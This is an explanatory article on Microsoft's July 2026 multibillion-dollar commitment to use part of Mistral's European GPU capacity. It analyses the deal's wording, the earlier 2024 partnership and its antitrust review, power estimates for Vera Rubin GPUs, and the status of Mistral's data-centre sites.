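# Microsoft's multibillion-dollar commitment to use Mistral's European computing capacity

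## What did Microsoft and Mistral agree in July 2026?

On 21 July 2026 Microsoft, the American software company, agreed to use part of the AI computing capacity that Mistral, a French developer of AI models, is building in Europe. The two companies called the agreement "multibillion-dollar" but gave no exact sum. Microsoft will pay Mistral as a customer, although several news reports that day made it sound like an investor.

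### The companies and the basic terms

Microsoft is involved mainly through Azure, its cloud business, which rents out computing power and software over the internet. Arthur Mensch, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, three French researchers who had worked at Google and Meta, founded Mistral in the spring of 2023 (Fortune, 2024). Mistral is best known for open-weight models, which customers can download, adapt and run on their own machines. It has grown quickly but is still small beside its American rivals. *French AI company Mistral hits $24 billion valuation in funding round* (Landauro and Howcroft, Reuters, September 2026) reported that Mistral had more than 125 customers and expected to reach $1 billion of annual recurring revenue by the end of the year. Investors valued Anthropic, the American developer, at nearly 40 times Mistral's $24 billion.

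Mistral has a second business, Mistral Compute, which sells computing capacity to other organisations. High-end chips are scarce, and several model developers now sell computing power to others. Hürriyet Daily News' *Microsoft strikes 'multi-billion dollar' deal for Mistral's AI computing power* gives the example of Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, which struck a deal with Anthropic in May 2026.

Mistral sells time on graphics processing units (GPUs), processors that do very many calculations at once. Developers use GPUs both to train AI models and to run them. Nvidia, another American company, makes all the GPUs relevant here, and Mistral is adding its newest generation, called Vera Rubin. Training produces a model from data. Large numbers of GPUs work together, often for weeks, adjusting the model's internal numbers until its outputs improve. Inference means running the finished model for users, and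 it continues as long as the model has users. Training and inference can share hardware or run at separate sites. VentureBeat (2026) reported that Mistral planned a facility for inference alone at Les Ulis, south of Paris.

Data-centre companies usually measure a site by the electrical power it can supply, in megawatts (MW), because power limits how many GPUs can run there at once. Les Ulis is a 10 MW site. Mistral wants 1,000 MW, or one gigawatt, by 2030, equivalent to a hundred sites of that size. Jeffrey Dastin reported the target for Reuters in *Microsoft to fund Mistral's European AI expansion in multibillion-dollar deal*, after a joint interview with Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, and Mensch, Mistral's chief executive.

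A capacity commitment is a contractual promise to pay for computing over a period, often before the seller has installed the equipment. The customer reserves scarce GPUs instead of renting them by the hour, when none may be available. The seller gets income it can plan around and show to lenders. Terms vary, but probably the most important is whether the customer must pay for reserved capacity it doesn't use, an arrangement the industry calls take-or-pay.

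### The infrastructure passage, clause by clause

Most of the companies' joint statement is about software. Infrastructure gets a subheading, one summary point and two short paragraphs. Outsiders have no contract to read and little other evidence of what was agreed, so the statement's wording is worth reading closely.

Mistral is building the computing capacity. Microsoft and Mistral (2026) wrote that Mistral is adding "its GPU capacity" and will use "thousands" of Vera Rubin chips to do so, and they never describe Microsoft as buying the chips or constructing the buildings. In the same document, Ian Buck, a vice president at Nvidia, described Mistral and Microsoft together as deploying Vera Rubin systems, but a supplier's loosely worded compliment to two customers is weak evidence of joint ownership. The "thousands" of GPUs refers to Mistral's expansion for all its customers, and the companies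 did not give a number for Microsoft.

Microsoft will use the capacity for "AI development" and to deliver its own cloud and AI services. "AI development" could mean work on Microsoft's own models or development by its customers. Dastin's report suggests that it at least partly means the customers' work, since he wrote that Azure customers will be able to develop software using Mistral's data centres in France. In that case Microsoft would partly be reselling Mistral's computing under the Azure name. The wording also allows Microsoft to train or run its own models there.

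The only description of how much Microsoft will use is "part of this capacity", meaning part of the AI computing that Mistral is expanding in Europe. That rules out a contract for everything Mistral builds, but the share could still be 5 per cent or 90 per cent. It is also unclear whether Microsoft has reserved a fixed block of machines or a percentage that will grow as Mistral builds.

The companies were even vaguer in writing that the new GPUs would provide "a shared platform for training, inference and large-scale deployment". This most naturally means that Microsoft, Mistral and Mistral's other customers will all use the same installations, but it could also mean that the hardware will switch between kinds of work, with GPUs training a model in March and answering users' questions in April. If everyone draws on one pool of GPUs, somebody has to decide who waits when it is full, and the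 companies published no rule for that. Microsoft would share little more than the building and the power supply with the other users if it had its own block of GPUs.

One sentence places the deal within Microsoft's wider practice of combining "its own datacenters, leased facilities and strategic collaborations with third-party providers". The companies did not say which of these the Mistral deal is. In a leased facility, Microsoft would typically rent the building and install its own equipment, whereas a third-party provider owns the equipment and sells the use of it. The third-party description fits better because Mistral is adding "its" GPU capacity, but this is an inference from one word. The industry analyst Nick Patience (2026), in *Microsoft and Mistral Expand Ties. Sovereignty, or Just Optionality?*, noted that Microsoft described the arrangement as one option among several. This also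 suggests that Microsoft is taking on an extra supplier.

The companies called Microsoft's planned use of the GPUs "a multibillion dollar commitment from Microsoft", so the sum covers computing, not the distribution of Mistral's models. "Commitment" suggests a binding promise, but the sum could be a guaranteed minimum or a larger total that depends on Microsoft taking up options later. Mensch declined to give Dastin any specifics. AFP also reported that the companies specified neither the exact value nor the amount of computing power (*Microsoft Strikes 'Multi-billion Dollar' Deal for Mistral's AI Computing Power*, Asharq Al-Awsat, 2026). A month later, when announcing a separate deal in Saudi Arabia, Mistral (2026) still described the Microsoft agreement only as an expanded partnership "to increase compute capacity in Europe".

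The rest of the July announcement concerns Mistral's models. Microsoft now offers Mistral Medium 3.5 and the document-reading model OCR 4 in Foundry, its platform for building AI applications. It also offers Medium 3.5 in Copilot Studio, its tool for building assistants. Customers can also run Mistral models on Azure Local, a version of Microsoft's cloud software for machines on their own premises, including those with no outside connection.

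### Invest, fund, spend or use

Journalists used at least four verbs to describe Microsoft's multibillion-dollar commitment, and each implies a different flow of money.

If Microsoft invested a hypothetical $1 billion in Mistral, Mistral would receive the money at or soon after signing and could spend it on GPUs, salaries or whatever else the terms allowed. Microsoft would receive shares or a bond, and would gain or lose as Mistral's fortunes changed. If Microsoft instead bought $1 billion of computing over five years and paid as it went, Mistral would receive $200 million a year, starting only once the GPUs were running. Mistral would have to find the money for the GPUs elsewhere, and Microsoft would own nothing at the end. A large prepayment would fall between the two cases, but neither company has said whether the contract includes one.

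The News International's *Microsoft signs billion-bollar deal to scale Mistral AI in Europe* (2026) uses "invest", the least accurate of the verbs. The article's next sentence follows Dastin's Reuters report almost word for word, so "invest" probably began as a rewording of his "spend". The difference matters because "invest" can imply that Microsoft bought a stake in Mistral. Dastin mentioned a Bloomberg report that Mistral was in talks to raise money at a valuation of €20 billion, about $22.7 billion at the exchange rate he used. At that price, even $2 billion, the least that "multibillion" normally means, would have bought Microsoft roughly 8 to 9 per cent of the company.

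Smith told Dastin that the deal did not include any new financial stake in Mistral. Microsoft was already a small investor through the 2024 partnership. Mistral's finance chief, Johan Bergqvist, told Landauro and Howcroft that Microsoft did not take part when Mistral sold new shares in September 2026. Mistral's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier* also does not list Microsoft among the investors.

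"Fund" is harder to judge. Quartz (2026) reported that Microsoft had pledged billions to fund the growth of Mistral's data centres. Dastin's Reuters report and Stanciuc's (2026) article in The Next Web share the headline *Microsoft to fund Mistral's European AI expansion in multibillion-dollar deal*. Stanciuc wrote that Microsoft would "bankroll" a large slice of the build-out, and a line under the headline mentions "cash and chips", although the companies say the chips come from Mistral's side. Literally, "fund" means that Microsoft's money pays for construction, which would be true if Microsoft pays in advance. It would be true in a weaker sense if Mistral uses the signed contract to borrow the money for construction. Nobody outside the two companies can say which applies.

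The body of Dastin's report uses "spend", which is safe because it implies nothing about timing or about what Microsoft gets in return beyond the infrastructure itself. AFP's verb, "use", is closest to the companies' own wording in the joint statement, where "leverage" means the same thing. Strictly, Microsoft has committed to use computing and to pay for it, and any claim about financing needs other evidence.

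### The 2024 partnership ran the other way

Microsoft and Mistral had been partners for more than two years by then, but the terms of their first agreement, announced on 26 February 2024, were nearly the reverse. Microsoft promised to provide Mistral with Azure supercomputers for training its flagship models and for inference. It also agreed to sell those models to Azure customers, starting with Mistral Large, and the companies said they would explore joint research.

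The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which polices mergers in the United Kingdom, disclosed more of the terms. According to its *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with Mistral AI* (2024), Mistral made a "compute commitment" to use Azure infrastructure over several years, but the CMA blacked out the amount and the number of years at the companies' request. Microsoft also invested €15 million in convertible bonds, which are loans that turn into shares when Mistral next raises money from investors. Mistral was then worth about $2 billion, so Microsoft's €15 million, roughly $16 million, would convert into about 0.8 per cent of the company. Nvidia invested more than Microsoft in the same bond issue.

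The investment was small but drew attention in Brussels. Microsoft added to that attention by first telling reporters that it had invested without taking a stake, then explaining that the investment would convert into one. The European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, said within a day that it would analyse the agreement. Associated Press (2024) reported that the analysis was part of a broader review of deals between large technology companies and AI developers.

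The CMA announced its decision on 17 May 2024 and published the full text, with its reasons, four days later. Under British law it could review the partnership as a merger only if Microsoft had gained at least "material influence" over Mistral's commercial policy, so it examined four possible sources of that influence. Microsoft would hold less than 1 per cent of Mistral's shares, with no veto and no board seat. The Azure commitment covered a "relatively modest proportion" of the computing Mistral had under contract, most of which came from other suppliers. Mistral remained free to sell its models through Amazon and others. Joint research was only a possibility. The CMA concluded that it had no jurisdiction and closed the case.

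Under the 2026 agreement, Mistral supplies the GPUs and Microsoft commits to paying for their use, the reverse of their 2024 roles. Microsoft still distributes Mistral's models to its own customers, as it did in 2024. The companies did not say in July whether Mistral still rents machines from Azure, so each may now be a customer of the other.

Some commentators have connected this history with the absence of new equity. Stanciuc's article says the structure "reads as a careful answer to Brussels", and IO+'s *Microsoft and Mistral deepen ties for European AI sovereignty* (2026) described a deal "without antitrust hurdles". Neither company gave this reason in the joint statement or in Dastin's account of the interview, so it is an inference by outsiders. The inference has some merit, because €15 million of convertible bonds drew the Commission's interest within a day, and a share purchase in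 the billions would have drawn much more.

It would be an unreliable legal strategy, though, because merger rules can apply even when no shares change hands. Morrison Foerster's commentary on the 2024 decision, *UK CMA Provides First Insights into the Application of UK Merger Control*, explains that the CMA can find material influence without an equity stake, for instance where a contract leaves one company economically dependent on the other. EU merger law asks about "decisive influence", which a company can acquire through contracts as well as shares, according to the competition lawyer Alex Haffner in ITPro's *Microsoft's Mistral AI partnership has EU regulators concerned*. A big investment doesn't automatically amount to a merger, either. ABC News' *European Union's competition boss signals fresh AI scrutiny for Microsoft-OpenAI deal* reports that the Commission dropped its merger review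 of Microsoft's far larger partnership with OpenAI after concluding that Microsoft had not gained control.

If a regulator examined the 2026 agreement, it would have to ask whether Mistral depends on Microsoft as a buyer. In 2024 the CMA's concern was that Mistral might come to depend on Microsoft as a supplier, but it also expressly counts customer relationships and financial dependency among the possible sources of influence. A contract worth billions is large for a company that expects $1 billion of annual recurring revenue, even with the payments spread over several years. The lack of a stake therefore doesn't settle the antitrust question. A more ordinary explanation for it is that Microsoft wanted more GPUs in Europe and Mistral was about to have some.

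### Disclosed and undisclosed

Microsoft and Mistral disclosed, in the joint statement or the Reuters interview:

- that Mistral is expanding its GPU capacity in Europe with thousands of Vera Rubin GPUs
- that Microsoft will use part of that capacity, for AI development and for its cloud and AI services
- that Microsoft's commitment is "multibillion dollar"
- that the deal gives Microsoft no new financial stake in Mistral
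- which Mistral models Microsoft will distribute, and through which products

They did not disclose:

- the exact value, or the length of the contract
- the number of GPUs or megawatts for Microsoft, or its share of the total
- delivery dates
- whether Microsoft pays in advance, and whether it must pay for capacity it does not use
- whether Microsoft has GPUs to itself or draws on a common pool, and who has priority if the pool is full

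## How much computing capacity is involved?

Mistral is adding "thousands" of Vera Rubin GPUs, which is the only quantity available for an estimate. Power figures from Nvidia and server makers suggest that 10,000 of these GPUs would need about 35 MW. Since "thousands" could mean anything from 2,000 to 20,000, Mistral's expansion probably amounts to between 5 and 90 MW. Microsoft will use an unknown share of that.

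### How many is "thousands"?

Nvidia's post about the deal, published the same day, gives two different numbers. One paragraph repeats the "thousands" from the joint statement. The next gives "tens of thousands of GPUs" for Mistral Compute and Microsoft's European AI infrastructure together, so the larger number could include GPUs that Microsoft is installing in its own European data centres. BTW Media also thought the two numbers might cover different things, and used "thousands" for the deal itself. That seems right, because Mistral endorsed that number.

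A figure of 30,000 GPUs is best treated as a high case. "Thousands" can technically include 30,000, but companies announcing a multibillion-dollar deal have little reason to say "thousands" when they could say "tens of thousands".

Later publications don't specify the capacity more precisely. Mistral AI's *In-region inference, open models, and new European infrastructure for sovereign AI* (2026), published three weeks after the deal, describes the company's capacity plans up to 2030 but gives no figure for Microsoft. In September, La Clé Publique's *Mistral lève 3 milliards pour sa capacité de calcul européenne* (2026) still described the capacity only as "une partie" (a part) of Mistral's GPU infrastructure. Neither company appears to have published a GPU count or megawatt figure for Microsoft by early December 2026.

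### What a Vera Rubin rack contains

Nvidia's main Vera Rubin product is the NVL72, a rack, or cabinet, of equipment. According to Nvidia's specifications, it holds 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 Vera CPUs, the general-purpose processors that prepare and distribute the work. Fast connections join the GPUs so software can treat the rack as one very large processor. At 72 GPUs per rack, Mistral's order is probably between 28 racks (2,000 GPUs) and 278 racks (20,000 GPUs).

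GPU counts for the same rack can differ by a factor of two because Nvidia has changed what it counts as a GPU. Each Rubin GPU is a package containing two large processor chips and their memory. Nvidia used to count the processor chips and called the rack NVL144, the name used in Introl's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin breaks the GPU mold with 600-kilowatt racks*. It now counts packages and calls the rack NVL72. The GPU count in the July announcement almost certainly refers to packages. If it refers to processor chips instead, the power estimates below are double what they should be.

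Nvidia rates a Vera Rubin rack at 3,600 petaflops for inference, or 3.6 billion billion calculations per second. This is a peak rating that assumes low-precision arithmetic and that the chip can skip many of the zeros in a calculation, so real work will run slower. An Nvidia slide that Introl reproduced put the rack at 3.3 times the performance of a GB300 rack. GB300 is the improved version of GB200, and both belong to the previous generation, Grace Blackwell.

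Nvidia's larger claimed gains for Vera Rubin are over the older GB200. It advertises up to ten times as many tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes) per megawatt, and projects that Vera Rubin can train one common type of large model with a quarter as many GPUs. CoreWeave, an American company that rents out GPUs, measured a tenfold gain over Grace Blackwell on a working rack. That is better evidence than a projection, but it is one test of one model, DeepSeek-R1, by a company that works closely with Nvidia.

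The new racks also need much more electricity. Nvidia's technical documentation gives a design power of 227 kilowatts (kW) per rack at the highest setting, and Supermicro's *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* has the same number. Other server makers list similar figures, with up to 240 kW in GIGABYTE's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* and about 190 to 230 kW or more in 2CRSi's *NVIDIA Rubin vs Blackwell*. Most of the spread comes from the power setting. Hashrate Index gives about 190 kW for the setting with the most work per watt and 230 kW for the one with the most work overall. Tom's Hardware reported that Nvidia had raised the power of each GPU by 500 watts to 2,300 watts. At that level the 72 GPUs alone would draw 166 kW, nearly three quarters of the rack's total.

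A GB200 or GB300 rack draws 120 to 140 kW, according to valley.town's *Vera Rubin Decoded Pt. 5*, a Korean blog post. TweakTown's *AI servers of the future* gives 132 kW for GB200, which is within that range. A Vera Rubin rack therefore uses 1.6 to 1.9 times the power of a GB300 rack for 3.3 times the peak performance, so peak performance per watt roughly doubles at best. Nvidia advertises a tenfold gain, but that figure applies to particular inference jobs.

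### Were the racks shipping by late 2026?

Nvidia is shipping its Vera Rubin hardware, though not necessarily to Mistral. In July it named five cloud companies with Vera Rubin racks already running, including Microsoft's Azure. Mistral wasn't among them, although Nvidia included it in a looser list of companies "deploying" the hardware. On 17 November Nvidia told investors that the NVL72 "has shipped". Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, reported $20 billion of Vera Rubin revenue in its first quarter. That is a little under a fifth of Nvidia's data-centre revenue for the same three months, so Nvidia was shipping far more than samples.

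Less information is available about Mistral's own order. The Mistral Compute product page lists GB200, GB300 and B300 GPUs, all from the Blackwell generation, but not Vera Rubin. Evertiq (2026) reported that Mistral's Swedish data centre, due in 2027, will use Vera Rubin. Mistral may have received some racks earlier without announcing it.

### Converting GPUs into megawatts

Dividing the rack's 227 kW by its 72 GPUs gives 3.15 kW per GPU, including its share of the power for the CPUs and networking inside the rack.

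A data centre also needs power for cooling, storage, and the network between racks, and loses some converting the supply to the right voltage. Engineers often describe a site's efficiency by its power usage effectiveness, the total power divided by the power that reaches the computing equipment. Mistral hasn't published that ratio for its Vera Rubin sites, but two published designs give reasonable limits.

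Supermicro's more conservative design allows 5 MW for 16 racks containing a total of 1,152 GPUs, or 4.34 kW per GPU. That is 38 per cent more than the rack figure.

Nvidia's design fits 40,000 GPUs into 100 MW, or 2.5 kW each. This is less than the 3.15 kW per GPU that the rack alone needs at full power, because racks seldom all peak at the same moment and Nvidia's power-management system, MaxLPS, moves unused power from one to another. The design also cools the racks with water at 45°C, warm enough that many sites can do without chillers for much of the year. Nvidia claims that these measures together fit up to 40 per cent more GPUs into the same site. It warns that there is less power to spare when the GPUs are training models, so 2.5 kW is more realistic for a site that mostly does inference.

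Without the 40 per cent gain from Nvidia's design, the same 100 MW would hold about 28,600 GPUs at 3.5 kW each. This middle estimate is 11 per cent higher than the rack figure.

Ten thousand GPUs fill 139 racks. At 227 kW each, the racks draw about 31.5 MW, and another 11 per cent brings the total to 35 MW. The table repeats this calculation for a small, a medium and a large order. All the megawatt figures are estimates.

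| Vera Rubin GPUs | Racks | Low (2.5 kW per GPU) | Middle (3.5 kW) | High (4.34 kW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 42 | 7.5 MW | 10.5 MW | 13 MW |
| 10,000 | 139 | 25 MW | 35 MW | 43 MW |
| 30,000 | 417 | 75 MW | 105 MW | 130 MW |

The estimate of total power depends far more on the number of GPUs than on the power per GPU. Using the high figure for power per GPU instead of the low one adds about 70 per cent, while assuming 30,000 GPUs instead of 3,000 multiplies the estimate by ten. A GPU count from either company would therefore remove most of the uncertainty, and better engineering data would help very little.

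These estimates are for Mistral's whole expansion. If Mistral adds 10,000 GPUs and Microsoft takes between 5 and 90 per cent of them, Microsoft's share is 2 to 32 MW. The bottom of that range is very unlikely given the multibillion-dollar price.

### Testing the method on existing equipment

The published figures for Mistral's current GPUs are inconsistent, so they don't provide a clear check on this arithmetic. Linklaters, a law firm that advised the banks lending to Mistral, wrote that the loan would pay for 13,800 GB300 GPUs at Bruyères-le-Châtel, near Paris, and would bring "Mistral AI's powered capacity to 44 MW". Dividing 44 MW by 13,800 gives about 3.2 kW per GPU.

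That is too much power per GPU for GB300. A GB300 rack uses 120 to 140 kW, or 1.7 to 1.9 kW per GPU, so the site would need 64 to 91 per cent more power for cooling and everything else. The two Vera Rubin designs would need 11 to 38 per cent more.

The most likely explanation is that the 44 MW also powers other equipment. Linklaters describes it as a total for the company, and Mistral already had older GPUs. Mistral's timeline shows GB200 racks arriving in July 2025 and GB300 racks in December. Nvidia put the first deployment at 18,000 GB200s, already operating by the summer of 2026. If some of the 44 MW goes to the GB200s, dividing all of it by the 13,800 newer GPUs overstates the power used per GPU.

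Dividing the 44 MW across both sets, 31,800 GPUs in total, doesn't work either. It gives 1.4 kW each, less than the racks alone would need at full power. Nvidia also described the 44 MW as a single new data centre at Bruyères-le-Châtel, not a company total. Some of the older GPUs may be elsewhere, since BeBeez reported in 2025 that Mistral was working with two partners, Eclairion and Scaleway, to bring them online. The right number for GB300 must be between 1.4 and 3.2 kW, and Mistral's figures can't narrow that range further.

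The difference in power use between GPU generations affects any estimate of the new site based on Mistral's existing one. If a GB300 rack needs 130 kW, a Vera Rubin rack needs about 1.75 times as much. Scaling the existing site's 3.2 kW per GPU by that ratio gives 5.6 kW per Vera Rubin GPU, or 56 MW for 10,000 of them, which is 60 per cent above the middle estimate.

A planned campus in Texas provides a cleaner test of this method. Nscale, a data-centre company, agreed in 2025 to supply Microsoft with GPUs at several sites. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported about 104,000 of them for Texas, with an initial capacity of 240 MW, and GuruFocus' *Nscale Signs Landmark Deal with Microsoft for 200,000 NVIDIA GPUs* identifies them as GB300s. Adding 11 to 38 per cent to the power of a GB300 rack gives between 1.9 and 2.7 kW per GPU, a range that includes the 2.3 kW implied by the developer's plans. At 2.3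 kW each, Mistral's 13,800 GB300s would use about 32 of the 44 MW.

### Beside Mistral's targets and a hyperscale site

Mistral aims for 200 MW of capacity across Europe by the end of 2027, according to Linklaters, and up to 1 GW by 2030. On the middle estimate, 10,000 Vera Rubin GPUs would account for about a sixth of the 2027 target and 3.5 per cent of the 2030 target. Even 30,000 would account for a little over half of the 2027 target.

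Expanding from 44 MW to 200 MW would add 156 MW. If Mistral did this entirely with Vera Rubin, it would need about 45,000 GPUs on the middle estimate and 36,000 on the high one. The July announcement referred to "thousands" of GPUs, a word not normally used for numbers that large. Those GPUs are therefore probably only part of the expansion, unless the companies understated the number.

The instalment might be no larger than a single site. AI Directory lists the Swedish data centre at 23 MW, enough for between 5,300 and 9,200 Vera Rubin GPUs. That site alone could supply the "thousands" of GPUs, though neither company has said that Microsoft will use it.

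These are modest amounts for Microsoft. The Texas campus is a hyperscale site, a very large data centre that serves the biggest cloud companies. Its first 240 MW is about seven times what 10,000 Vera Rubin GPUs would need, and Nscale designed the campus to grow to 1.2 GW, more than Mistral's 2030 target for all of Europe. Microsoft's full agreement with Nscale covers roughly 200,000 GB300s.

Comparing megawatts understates the newer hardware's performance. At Nvidia's 3.3-fold ratio of peak performance, 10,000 Vera Rubin GPUs would match about 33,000 GB300s, or nearly a third of the planned Texas total. The gap is also smaller within Europe, where Nscale's site for Microsoft at Sines, Portugal, will have about 12,600 GPUs at full capacity. The 10,000 Vera Rubin GPUs would have more than twice that site's peak performance.

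## Where is the capacity, and when will it be running?

Microsoft and Mistral have said only that the capacity is in Europe, and no public source links Microsoft's share to a particular site. Mistral has four known sites, three around Paris and one in Sweden. Three of the four are due by the end of 2027 and total 77 MW, against Mistral's target of 200 MW for that date. The fourth and largest, at Fouju, is due in early 2028. Mistral probably won't have large numbers of Vera Rubin GPUs running before 2027, though Microsoft could start on a small scale earlier.

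### Europe or France?

In their joint statement, Microsoft and Mistral described the capacity as "Europe-based GPU infrastructure" and mentioned no country or site. Dastin wrote that Azure customers would be able to use Mistral's "data centers in France". He had interviewed Smith and Mensch, so the location may have come from them, but he didn't attribute it to either. SiliconANGLE's *Mistral AI strikes multibillion-dollar deal with Microsoft to build out Azure infrastructure* (2026) also gives France as the location. It came out the same evening with very similar wording, so it probably repeats Dastin's Reuters report and isn't independent evidence.

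Both descriptions can be right. Azure customers might get capacity in France while Microsoft uses GPUs elsewhere for its own services. Dastin may also have written "France" because Mistral's working data centres were all there in July.

Sweden is the only other European country where Mistral has announced a site. The European Investment Bank (EIB), the EU's lending institution, is considering a loan for Mistral's expansion. Its project summary from early July, *TECH-EU MISTRAL AI GPU PROJECT FINANCING* (2026), covers computing infrastructure in "France and Sweden". The EIB was still appraising the project then, so the summary shows only where Mistral planned to build.

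### Bruyères-le-Châtel

Mistral's main site is at Bruyères-le-Châtel, south of Paris, next to a research centre of the French atomic energy commission. Eclairion, a French company that specialises in high-density data centres, built the site. Mistral announced the partnership in February 2025. In March 2026 it borrowed $830 million for the site's 13,800 GB300 GPUs.

Some reports make this look like two sites. The Next Web's *Five of Europe’s biggest companies just bought compute Mistral has not built* (2026) describes a 44 MW facility south of Paris and an additional 40 MW GPU cluster, hosted by the cloud company Scaleway in an Eclairion building in the Paris region, which would total 84 MW if read literally.

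The 40 MW cluster and the 44 MW site at Bruyères-le-Châtel are almost certainly the same place. Laurent (2026), in *Mistral réunit 722 millions d’euros pour financer l’achat de 13 800 GPU NVIDIA*, identifies Eclairion as the builder at Bruyères-le-Châtel. w.media's *Mistral announces AI data center expansion plans, forays into industrial AI engineering* (2026) calls Bruyères-le-Châtel an "existing 40 MW training site", so 40 MW is probably an older or rounded figure for the site that Mistral now puts at 44 MW. Mistral's own announcement, reproduced in Pulse 2.0's *Mistral AI*, also gives 44 MW as the company's total, which is too small to include a separate 40 MW cluster.

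The GPU counts are harder to reconcile because 44 MW is too little to power both the 13,800 GB300s and the 18,000 GB200s that NVIDIA reported. Laurent noted that Mistral hadn't said what share of the 44 MW the GB300s would take.

The simplest explanation is that 18,000 is the total for both kinds of GPU, of which about 4,200 are GB200s. At 2.3 kW per GPU, the figure implied by the plans for Nscale's Texas campus, 18,000 GPUs would need about 41 MW, which is close to both published figures for the site. Nvidia would then have been wrong to call all 18,000 of them GB200s, an easy mistake in a post that covers the whole French AI industry. Nvidia may also have repeated the number from Mistral's 2025 plan, with Mistral later buying GB300s for part of the order. Either way, about 18,000 is a better estimate of the total than the sum of the two counts.

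Linklaters gave the second quarter of 2026 as the date for the new GPUs at Bruyères-le-Châtel. There was some reason to doubt that date. According to Laurent, Bloomberg reported in March that Fluidstack, the company that was going to install and connect the equipment, had revised its French plans to concentrate on the United States. But the change mainly concerned a separate $10 billion project at Bosquel, in the Somme. Laurent didn't report that Fluidstack had left Bruyères-le-Châtel, although he pointed out that Mistral's March announcement mentioned no industrial partners.

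At least part of the site was working by the end of the second quarter. w.media described it as an existing site in late May. In June, NVIDIA called the first deployment "already operational" but wrote in the same passage that Mistral "is building" the 44 MW data centre. The most likely explanation is that the older GPUs were running while Mistral was still installing some of the GB300s. Mistral doesn't appear to have announced when all 13,800 were in use, so it's reasonable to say that the site opened "on time", but not yet that the full 44 MW was running on time.

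### Les Ulis

The 10 MW inference site in Les Ulis is in Essonne, the same department as Bruyères-le-Châtel. Mistral's *AI Now Summit 2026* (2026), published on 28 May, gives its opening date as the third quarter of 2026. Mistral said the site would give it direct control over its capacity and reduce the risk of a computing shortage. It didn't specify the GPUs or name a landlord.

Five days later, the data-centre landlord Digital Realty announced that it would host a 10 MW Mistral cluster at its Paris South campus (Alsop, 2026, *Mistral AI leverages Digital Realty to expand its AI services across Europe*). Neither announcement mentions the other, but they came in the same week and describe sites of the same size in the same part of the Paris region. Alsop also wrote about fast connections to Mistral's services for businesses, which an inference site would need. The two announcements probably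 describe one site, with Digital Realty providing the building and Mistral the GPUs. If the sites are separate, Mistral has another 10 MW.

Mistral could have "direct control" as a tenant because, in this kind of arrangement, the tenant usually owns the computing equipment and decides who uses it, while the landlord looks after the power, cooling and physical security. Mistral would have more control than if it rented GPUs from a cloud company.

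The third quarter ended on 30 September. Mistral doesn't appear to have announced the opening since then, so it may have been delayed or may have happened without publicity.

### Borlänge, Sweden

Mistral's first site outside France is in Borlänge, central Sweden. The companies announced it in February 2026 as a €1.2 billion investment, but Mistral will be a tenant here too. BeBeez's *French AI firm Mistral signs $1.2bn deal to build EcoDataCenter facility* (2026) reports that Mistral will lease capacity from the Swedish company EcoDataCenter and that the first facilities will open in 2027. EcoDataCenter says in its own announcement, carried by Mynewsdesk, that it will design, build and operate the underlying infrastructure.

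Borlänge is the only one of the four sites that Mistral or a landlord has publicly linked to Vera Rubin GPUs. heise online's *European AI Autonomy* gives an initial capacity of 23 MW. EcoDataCenter says the site can grow considerably, but neither it nor Mistral has published a size or date for a second phase.

The companies also haven't said in which month or quarter of 2027 the site is due to open. New data centres often open with only part of their equipment and add the rest over several months, so if this one opens late in the year, some of the 23 MW might not be running until 2028.

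### Campus AI at Fouju

The data centre planned at Fouju, a village south-east of Paris, is far bigger than Mistral's other sites. Its developer, Campus AI, is a joint venture of Mistral, Nvidia, the French public investment bank Bpifrance and the Emirati investment fund MGX. Mistral is also one of Campus AI's customers.

Mistral has secured 96 MW as a customer, more than the other three sites combined, and this can rise to 200 MW. La Clé Publique reported that Mistral would use the capacity to train its own models and run its customers' models, starting in early 2028.

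The campus would cover about 70 hectares. World Construction Network reported that the construction group Eiffage had won a contract there, and that the site would have up to 12 data-centre buildings and two electrical substations. DC Byte, which tracks data-centre projects, put the start of construction in the second half of 2026. That leaves about 13 to 20 months before an opening in early 2028, which is fast for a new site of this size, though Campus AI needs only the first phase by then.

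Published figures for the whole campus range from 850 MW to 1,400 MW, but the difference doesn't affect Mistral's first 96 MW. The regional environment authority estimates that the 11 buildings in the plans would consume 850 MW, while 1,400 MW is the most the grid connection could eventually supply. DC Byte lists 1,400 MW as computing capacity, which is too high if the grid connection is limited to 1,400 MW, because the site also needs power for cooling.

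The table gives the position in early December 2026. "Not published" means that neither Mistral nor a landlord appears to have given a figure.

| Site | Owner or landlord | Power for Mistral | GPUs | Status and date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bruyères-le-Châtel, France | Eclairion (builder) | 44 MW | 13,800 GB300, plus perhaps 4,200 GB200 (estimate) | At least partly running since the second quarter of 2026 |
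| Les Ulis, France | Probably Digital Realty | 10 MW | Not published | Due in the third quarter of 2026; opening not confirmed |
| Borlänge, Sweden | EcoDataCenter | 23 MW at first | Vera Rubin, number not published | Due in 2027 |
| Fouju, France | Campus AI, part-owned by Mistral | 96 MW, rising to 200 MW | Not published | Due from early 2028 |

### Can Mistral reach 200 MW by the end of 2027?

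The three sites due by the end of 2027 total 77 MW: 44 MW at Bruyères-le-Châtel, 10 MW at Les Ulis and 23 MW at Borlänge. That is 39 per cent of the 200 MW target and leaves 123 MW to find in about 13 months. If Digital Realty's cluster is separate from Les Ulis, the total is 87 MW and the gap is 113 MW.

Fouju wouldn't close the gap even if it opened a few months early. With its first 96 MW, the total would be 173 MW.

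In the spring, heise online had already noted the shortfall, when the announced sites came to 67 MW against the 200 MW target. Mistral has since added two sites, but Les Ulis is small and Fouju is late.

Whether Mistral is on track may depend on what it means by its target. Linklaters wrote that Mistral's ambition was to "secure" 200 MW by the end of 2027, and a company can secure capacity by signing a contract for a building that isn't finished. By that definition Mistral already has 173 MW, or 277 MW if it takes everything available to it at Fouju. But Euronews (2026) wrote that Mistral was looking to "build" 200 MW by 2027, and The Next Web treated the end of 2027 as a date when outsiders could check that the capacity existed. If the target means finished capacity, Mistral is a long way behind.

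Both versions probably come from the same announcement in March, so they may differ only in a journalist's choice of verb. But the difference matters to customers, who can only use capacity that is running. In late 2027, Mistral could truthfully say it had "secured" 200 MW while having only 77 MW switched on.

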